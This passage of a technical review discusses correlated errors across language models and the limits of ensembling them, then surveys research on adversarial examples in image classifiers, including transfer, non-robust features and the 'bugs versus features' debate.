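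Averaging a model's answers still reduced its error very little, because their mean was usually far from the truth. Differences in mean error between problems accounted for a median of 90.6% of the error variance. Averaging 30 answers reduced a model's error by a median of 1.7%, whereas 30 answers that were independent and unbiased on each problem would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Higher sampling temperatures, which make answers more varied, changed the error of averaged answers by about 1% at most.

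Different models made similar errors. The correlation between two models' mean errors averaged 0.827. Problems with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. After removing this trend, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69.

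Discussion made the models' answers agree more but did little to improve them. When models in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, but the variance of the problem-level error fell by only 0.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič used 15 models, none of them a frontier system, with extended reasoning switched off.

At least one stronger model behaves similarly. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate regression coefficients, which measure how much an outcome changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, the two developers and different wordings of the question. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and treating them as independent produced overconfident conclusions.

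Much of this error arose because the models tended to answer a different question, reporting the effect of each feature taken alone. With house prices, for example, extra bedrooms may go with a higher price overall but a lower one among houses of the same floor area. Two models can both make this mistake even if they have all the relevant facts.

### What a vote can recover

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, without internet access. On 305 four-option questions, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100% agreement, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

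A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote did worse partly because it counts weak and strong models equally. It still beat the models' average accuracy of 74.6% by almost ten points. If 15 models of that average accuracy had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the potential gain over the average.

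At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no unsupervised way of combining them recovers this knowledge. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random, each with a 25% chance of being right, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the questions.

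Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that accuracy mattered more than variety. They evaluated 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams built from each of those models alone, but no mixture was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and little relation to how strongly the members' errors correlated.

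### A factor common to all models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, explain why adding models eventually stops helping. In the simplest version of their theory, model $j$ has a hidden score on each yes/no question,

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\; U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \xi_j ,$$

where $U$ and $\xi_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. All models share the same $U$, which behaves like the question's easiness for language models in general, while $\xi_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. The scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold $\tau = \Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

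The limit of a vote among models with equal error rates below one half follows in three steps:

1. For a given $U$, the models err independently, each with probability $\Phi\big((\tau - \sqrt{\rho}\,U)/\sqrt{1-\rho}\big)$.
2. With very many models, the share that errs equals this probability. The majority is wrong when it exceeds one half, which happens when $U < \tau/\sqrt{\rho}$.
3. The vote's error rate therefore approaches

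$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule for combining the answers can't get below this floor. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ of the hidden scores | Error rate with infinitely many models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
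| 0.9 | 18.8% |

They tested the general version, in which each pair of models has its own correlation, by giving 12 models 8,366 yes/no questions made from medical exam questions. The average fitted correlation was 0.55, and the theory reproduced how often several models failed together. This correlation is larger than the corresponding kappa. If two models are each 80% accurate and $\rho$ is 0.55, both err on about 9% of questions instead of the 4% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. On film reviews, where every model was at least 91% accurate, the fitted correlation was 0.90.

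Turkmen and colleagues used these ideas to choose ensembles. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model that gives the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of those already chosen. On the medical questions, its best ensemble had five members and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for ensembles of the most accurate models. This was only slightly better than GPT-5-chat alone, which had an error rate of 16.9% in one run.

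On a second set of questions, the error rose from 14.1% with six models to about 17.1% with all 13. The theoretical floor can't explain this increase. The combining rule has to learn from data what each pattern of answers implies, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, many of which rarely occur.

### Whether families of models err together

The studies differ on how much a shared developer matters. Kim and colleagues found an effect on both leaderboards but not on the résumés. In the Fermi study, the correlation between two models' mean errors was 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

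Differences in design could account for the conflict. Kim and colleagues had 60,726 pairs of models on HuggingFace, compared with 105 in the Fermi study. Judging by the models' names, only 22 of those 105 pairs share a family, and 21 of those 22 are pairs of Qwen models. The Qwen models range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues found that models of different sizes agree less. Their regression separates the effect of size from that of the developer, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the correlations without adjusting for size. The problems with extreme answers also raise all the correlations, which could hide a modest family effect.

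The larger study is less precise than its number of pairs suggests, because each HuggingFace model appears in 348 of them. Still, other results support it. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues fitted correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) adjusted for each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and found that a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models had the most strongly correlated residuals of 276 pairs. Even the Fermi study found a higher correlation within one generation of a family, 0.871 compared with 0.824, though this was one of many exploratory tests.

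Manrique and colleagues report that their models cluster by capability instead of by developer, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. The clustering is based on raw agreement, which rises when two models are both accurate, so it gives little evidence about shared errors. Models from one family probably share more errors, but unrelated models share so many that using models from different developers removes only part of the problem.

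### Shared text, tempting options, hard questions and wrong keys

Models will fail together on hard questions even if they have nothing else in common, so a correlation between their errors doesn't establish its cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) re-examines answers from the same two leaderboards with a statistical baseline that includes each question's difficulty, which makes the apparent excess correlation much weaker or even reverses it. However, difficulty alone can't explain why two models choose the *same* wrong option, which requires an option that attracts them both.

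*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for the attraction of particular wrong answers on each question. Each model answers a question five times, giving up to 25 comparisons per pair of models. The baseline for that question comes from how often the other models' wrong answers match. If nearly every model that fails chooses option C, a pair that also chooses C shows no excess agreement.

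Both corrections estimate the baseline from language models' own answers. If a falsehood in widely shared text leads every model to choose option C, the question looks difficult and the option looks tempting, so the correction removes the effect of that text. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* makes the related point that the choice of models affects the estimated difficulty, and therefore the conclusion. The corrected measures can show whether two models are more alike than models usually are. But someone who relies on a vote among models needs the uncorrected figure, because errors shared by all the models do the most damage.

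Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, argues that language models share errors because they share training text. He asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Each question had only one wrong answer, so this is evidence that the models fail on the same questions, but not that they would choose the same wrong answer from several. Of the 172 errors, 75 concerned whether a script was "used for religion", a question on which the database and ordinary usage might well differ. The models' error patterns remained similar without that question. Overlapping training text is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't vary the text, so it can't rule out others.

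When the models agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for problems on which the models' answers were close to one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They found 29 among the 529 problems, or 5.5%. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the average size of the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key weren't its main source.

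Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, they can account for at most a tenth of the errors of a model that misses 30% of the questions, but up to half the errors of one that misses 6%. This could partly explain why accurate models share more errors in Kim and colleagues' data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in which the key lists B as correct but all four models tested answer D. The Colombian benchmark also has flawed questions. Two of its ten hardest refer to a resolution that the models never received, and another has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

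The remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. Correcting the answer key changes the score without changing the models. Rewording a question may not prevent a misunderstanding, since changing the prompt did not correct the one that Zou and Liu found. There is reason to expect models trained on different text to do better only if the errors come from the training text. Comparing the models' wrong answers with people's, as Geirhos and colleagues did for image networks, would help to identify such errors, because an option that is tempting in itself should attract people too.

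## Evidence that adversarial examples use learned features

An image altered to fool one network often fools a second, separately trained network, and both often give it the same wrong label. Researchers call this transfer. It would be puzzling if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's weights, because separately trained networks should not share the same accidents. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such accidents to bugs in hastily written programs, and argues that different programs are unlikely to have the same bug. One commenter objected that people solving the same programming puzzle often write the same bug. If so, something about the puzzle presumably makes that bug likely.

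A linear classifier shows how similar two models must be for an adversarial example to transfer between them. The classifier adds up $w_i x_i$ over the pixels of an image and chooses a class by the sign of the total. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the total by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which can be large even if $\epsilon$ is tiny, because there are many pixels. The same shifts change the total of a second classifier with weights $v_i$ by $\epsilon \sum_i v_i\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If there are 784 pixels, all the weights have the same size, and the signs of the two sets of weights are unrelated, most of the terms cancel. The typical effect is then $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 4%, of the effect on the first classifier, and it is as likely to push the total toward the correct class as away from it. If the signs agree on 60% of the pixels, the effect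 is 20% of that on the first classifier, and in the same harmful direction. Modest similarity between networks can therefore produce transfer, which almost never happens when the weights are unrelated.

### Early findings on transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and also reported that the examples transfer. In one experiment, they divided 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half, with hidden layers of different sizes, and network C on the other half, with the same architecture as A. Then they searched for the smallest changes to the test images that would make A misclassify all of them, and gave the altered images to B and C:

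| Change to the test images | Errors of B (same data as A) | Errors of C (other half of the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The change that fools A, enlarged | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters much more than its size. The smallest changes transferred poorly, probably because they move an image only just past the point where A's answer changes. The result for C is more surprising because A and C had no training images in common. Their shared weakness can't come from quirks of individual images, though it could come from patterns found in both halves of the data.

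In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that adversarial inputs fill broad, continuous regions. They argued against an earlier view, suggested by Szegedy and colleagues, that these inputs might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear one. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if the linear network had chosen among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

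Networks agree on the wrong label less reliably when there are more classes to choose from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that altered ImageNet pictures often made other networks err, but rarely made them give the label the attacker had chosen. The chosen label transferred well only when they built the example against several networks at once. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) offers a reason why some source networks are better than others for making examples whose chosen label transfers. Examples made with a slightly robust network alter many features that other networks also use, instead of a few especially vulnerable ones that some networks may lack.

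Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distinguished cases in which the second network makes the same mistake as the first from cases in which it makes a different one. The second network tended to make the same mistake, but they found different mistakes even between similar models, whatever the size of the perturbation.

Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that examples made for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, readily fooled Inception-v2, but examples made for Inception-v2 were much less effective against VGG networks. This would be expected if Inception-v2 used only some of the features that VGG networks use. An attack on a VGG network would then disturb all of its features, including the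 ones Inception-v2 needs, while an attack on Inception-v2 would leave many of the VGG network's features intact.

### Shared directions and shared data

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions fool two networks at once. The loss increases fastest in the direction of its gradient $g$ with respect to the image. If an attacker needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of that rate of increase, at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually orthogonal directions can each provide it, because the squared cosines of their angles with $g$ add up to no more than 1. An attacker who needs only a fifth of the maximum rate therefore has up to 25 such directions.

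For two fully connected networks trained on digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the source network, 25 of which also fooled the other. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. They also measured how far an image has to move before a network changes its answer. In the adversarial direction, this distance averaged 1.64 for a fully connected network, and a second network changed its answer within about 0.32 of the same point. The attacks moved images by up to 5, so they usually passed both points. A change of 5 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each pixel by 18% of its range, which a person would notice.

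Another of their attacks used no network at all. They took the digits 3 and 7, and shifted each image by a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, towards the other digit. The images gained at most a faint ghost of the other digit, and a person could still read them easily. All four kinds of model lost accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
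|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The direction of this attack depends only on the data, so the models' shared weakness must come at least partly from the data.

Tramèr and colleagues also made a dataset on which transfer fails. They changed two pixels in the centre of each image to have opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. On the ordinary digits, adversarial examples had transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Transfer therefore requires both models to be vulnerable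 through the same features.

### Useful and robust features

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) suggested that transfer might mean that adversarial changes carry real information about the wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues defined this idea precisely and tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such patterns.

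For two classes with labels $y = -1$ and $y = 1$, a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is $\rho$-useful if its correlation with the label is at least $\rho > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation stays at or above $\gamma$ when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

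$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those below a certain length, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A *non-robust feature* is useful on normal inputs, but the attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

In an invented example, each input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $x_2$, averages only 0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The attacker may move an input by a distance of up to 0.2:

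| Feature (scaled) | Correlation with the label | Correlation after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| $x_2$ | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Ordinary training favours the small number $x_2$ because it is the better predictor, even though the attacker can reverse it completely. *Adversarial training* replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss the attacker could cause, so relying on a feature like $x_2$ raises the loss.

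### Keeping only a robust network's features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it, even with the same training method. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a robust ResNet-50 with adversarial training and treated the activations $g(x)$ in its next-to-last layer as its features.

To rebuild a training image $x$, Ilyas and colleagues started from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's activations on it were close to $g(x)$. The rebuilt image kept the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses then have about the same values as in $x$. Any other feature should keep its value from the starting image, which has nothing to do with the label. They assume that adjusting the robust network's features doesn't change the others, which they can't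 guarantee.

They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with the features of a standard network:

| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, distance 0.25 | Under attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
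| Ordinary, rebuilt with robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with standard features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by less than 1% of its range. Ordinary training on the original images gave no protection against attacks of this size, but a network trained the same way on the images rebuilt with robust features classified more than a fifth of the attacked images correctly.

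Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as on the architecture and gradient descent. But the new network was much less robust than the one that supplied the features. Part of the loss arose because the rebuilt images differ from normal photographs. When the rebuilding started from random noise instead of other photographs, accuracy at distance 0.25 was 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on normal ones.

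The experiment is weaker evidence about the source of the vulnerability in ordinary training, because the rebuilt images carry information from a network that had already learned to be robust. Ilyas and colleagues themselves compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Their second experiment tests directly whether adversarial changes contain useful information. It has five steps:

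1. Train a standard network, the source, on normal images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly, by a distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures, so that the source network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class, and train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

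To a person, the new training set looks wrong. A picture labelled "deer" may plainly show a cat. In the random-target version, the target is equally likely to be any class. In the fixed-target version, every class has one target, so all the cats become "deer", for example. The networks had these accuracies on normal test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
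| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet one because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If every original class has the same number of test images, a network that always predicted "dog" would be right 58% of the time. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so the CIFAR-10 result does not depend on one test set.

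These accuracies are hard to explain if the changes are meaningless. Suppose the source network relies heavily on a pattern that happens to separate its training images but does not predict the classes of new ones. An attacker could then make the network classify an image as "deer" by strengthening that pattern. A new network trained on the altered images would learn that the pattern means "deer" and would fit its training set well. But the pattern would not help it recognize deer in normal photographs, so it would do no better there than guessing. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to conclude that the changes must alter features that predict the class of normal images.

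The random-target result could also be explained by some information about *robust* features leaking into the images. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can change by 0.1. With random labels, the average product of the feature and the label starts at zero. The attacker moves the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which raises the average to 0.1, and a network could learn from that. In the fixed-target version, all cats are relabelled as dogs and all dogs as cats, so the average starts at −1 and the attacker can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would associate it with the wrong class and do badly on normal images.

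Fixed targets make the test much stricter, because a network that relied only on visible shapes would label every normal cat a deer. The network trained on fixed targets gave the correct label to 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images and the shifted label to 16.2%. Both the visible content and the small changes predicted its training labels, but it evidently relied more on the small changes.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with a robust source network, whose answers seldom change when images are altered this slightly. With fixed targets, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of normal images and the shifted label to 65.5%, so it had learned the visible content, as a person would. With random targets, accuracy was 25.2%, well above the 10% expected by chance. This suggests that leakage could account for part of the original 63.3% with random targets,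 though it can't account for the 43.7% with fixed targets.

The result shows that adversarial changes made by a common method contain predictive features, but it doesn't show that all adversarial examples do. Engstrom and colleagues say they don't make that broader claim, and that some adversarial examples can arise from flaws such as overfitting.

### Learning and transfer across architectures

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, an architecture that readily learns the source network's features should be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the source. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on normal test images. Separately, they trained each architecture on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

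Architectures that learned more from the altered images were also more susceptible to transferred adversarial examples. The same pattern appeared when transfer counted only if the second network gave the label that the attacker had chosen. These measurements come from different trained networks, so the link can't be a quirk of one training run and must reflect what each architecture tends to learn. However, the experiment covers only five architectures and doesn't manipulate the features directly. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in some other way might also score high on both measures.

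Waseda and colleagues use the same account to explain why transferred examples sometimes cause two networks to make different mistakes. The networks may both use a feature but connect it to different classes. Later work qualifies how distinct and general the features behind adversarial examples are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are of little use to networks trained with a different kind of objective.

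### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model in which everything can be calculated. The label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With enough data, maximum-likelihood training finds the true $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and classifies $x$ by the sign of

$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu .$$

The earlier example with two numbers has this form if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent Gaussians within each class. The classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of $1/1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $0.1/0.0025 = 40$ for $x_2$. It is right on 98.7% of normal inputs, which is the best any classifier can do. If an attacker moves every input by 0.2 in the worst direction, which is almost exactly along $x_2$, accuracy falls to 9%.

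The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance used to limit the attacker and distance relative to the spread of the data. The attacker's limit treats a change of 0.2 in $x_1$ and in $x_2$ as equal, but that change is a fifth of a standard deviation in $x_1$ and four standard deviations in $x_2$. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker who faces a penalty on distance instead of a strict limit does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

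They also show what adversarial training does, in a slightly simplified version of the problem. It learns the true means, but replaces the covariance by

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12 \Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda \Sigma + \tfrac14 \Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. The formula inflates small variances by a larger factor than large ones. Taking $1/\lambda = 0.1$ for illustration, the variance of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of $x_2$ from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights become 0.84 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 40:

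| Classifier | Accuracy on normal inputs | Accuracy under attack, distance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Adversarially trained, $1/\lambda = 0.1$ | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| $x_1$ alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |

In this example, robustness lowers accuracy because the classifier has to give up most of a good predictor. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as enforcing a prior over features, one that the data alone would not supply. The model shows that non-robust features can arise in a simple, well-specified problem, but only the experiments can establish that photographs contain them.

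### Why the members of an ensemble fall together

Members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, training data and loss, so many of the same brittle features should be useful to each of them. If training also tends to settle on the same pattern when several would work, as Shah and colleagues found with simple features, different random starts will not make the members rely on different features. An attack on one member will then work on the others, and averaging their predictions will not remove the error they share.

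*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) studied how attacks transfer between two copies of an ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, as ensemble members do. The results suggested that attacks that most often fool the network they were made for may transfer least. Some adversarial changes therefore seem to depend on details that the two copies do not share.

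Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested whether averaging removes such details, and found that it gave almost no protection against adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits with different seeds, and altered images by shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, which is a visible change. A similar single network misclassified 89.4% of images altered to fool it. The ensemble of twelve misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% even when the images were altered to fool only one of its members.

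Exact posterior samples would not fix this if the features are really in the data. In the two-Gaussian example, if the prior includes the true means and variances, the posterior concentrates on them as the data accumulate, and all its samples approach the classifier with weights in the ratio 1 to 40. If an attacker changes a typical input from the positive class, $(1, 0.1)$, to $(1, -0.1)$, the posterior average favours the negative class by odds of $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, and nearly every sample favours it too. These odds are correct under the training distribution, and they mislead only because the attacker has produced an input that this distribution almost never produces.

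## Adversarial examples that are bugs, and what averaging removes

Ilyas and colleagues showed that a standard attack alters features that predict the class of normal images. Their experiments did not rule out other adversarial examples that exploit accidents of one network's weights, and averaging networks should remove the effect of those accidents. Nakkiran (2019) showed how to make such examples by using an ensemble to steer the attack, in a reply published in *Distill* and titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

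### Fooling one network and sparing the rest

A standard targeted attack changes an image in small steps, each of which lowers the loss $L(f, x, t)$. Here $f$ is the network under attack and $t$ is the label that the attacker wants. Nakkiran expected these steps to add real features of the target class. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into an "aeroplane" may well make the picture slightly bluer. To keep such features out, he trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ on CIFAR-10 photographs from different random starts, and lowered a combined loss:

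$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label $t$. The second keeps the other ten at the correct label $y$.

A linear approximation shows why this isolates the weaknesses of one network. Let $s + u$ be the direction in which a network's preference for the target class rises fastest. The part $s$ is the same for every network trained this way, while $u$ differs from seed to seed and averages to zero. A standard attack moves the image along $s + u$. If both terms of the combined loss contribute equally, the second subtracts the average direction of the other ten networks, which is close to $s$. The image then moves roughly along $u$. This affects $f$ but not a new network, whose $u$ points in a different direction.

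Nakkiran tested the images on freshly trained networks that were not among the ten. All the networks were ResNet18s, an 18-layer design:

| Attack | Limit on the change | Fools the attacked network | Same wrong label from a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 per colour value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Combined loss | 8/255 per colour value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Total distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
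| Combined loss | Total distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network trains on altered images that carry the label of the next class. With images from the combined loss and a limit of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label to 2.5% of normal test images and the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned the visible content of the images and nothing useful from the small changes. With images from the standard attack, it gave the correct label to 23.7% and the shifted label to 40.4%.

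These results show that, on balance, the changes carry no usable features of the target class. The changes may still contain features of the original class, because the second term can strengthen them, and a network that learned those features would also give the shifted labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was compatible with their more limited claim, and that fixing such bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that come from features. They took the failed retraining as support for their account. A new network learned nothing from the same images that did not transfer, and this result fell on the trend line of their earlier comparison between architectures. They also pointed to their fixed-target result, in which the small changes had outweighed the visible content. However, in Nakkiran's run with the standard attack and a limit of 8/255, the shifted label was the more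 common answer.

Nakkiran also inferred from the original result that an attacker who could alter every CIFAR-10 training image by a distance of 0.5, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the trained network misclassify cats as birds and dogs as deer about 44% of the time. Members of an ensemble normally train on the same images, so they would all learn the same misclassifications.

### Bugs that several networks could share

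Networks may share a weakness even if it doesn't come from a feature of the data. Nakkiran built a dataset of images that are all black or all white, where each pixel is −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The sign of the average pixel separates black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9.

A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was far more fragile. Changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

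Ensemble members that all fit the same thousand or so wrong labels must give wrong answers at the same points. Averaging could therefore leave some of the resulting vulnerability, although Nakkiran did not test this. Better inference would help if the likelihood allowed for label noise, because the posterior could then favour functions that ignore the wrong labels.

Whether the black-and-white images have non-robust features depends on the definition. Nakkiran rejects the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use, because under it every dataset has them. One can take a robust feature and reverse its value only on inputs that never occur in the data. The new function predicts the label just as well, but an attacker can reverse its value by moving an image slightly outside the data. Nakkiran argues that a useful definition should depend only on the data distribution, not on which functions a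 network might compute.

### Features that depend on the training objective

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* proposes a stricter criterion, under which a feature is useful only if networks can learn from it under several training objectives. The paper compares ordinary supervised training with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise.

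The experiments used images rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. After each network had trained on these images, a linear classifier on top of its activations measured what it had learned. The table gives the resulting accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as a fraction of the accuracy that the same objective reached with the original images:

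| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four objectives was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s.

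The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective. This doesn't contradict the original claim, which was only that the features predict labels. A pattern can predict labels well and still help little in filling in a missing patch. The original claim matters more for a deep ensemble, because its members all train on the same supervised objective and can all use the same shortcut.

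### Interference between stored features

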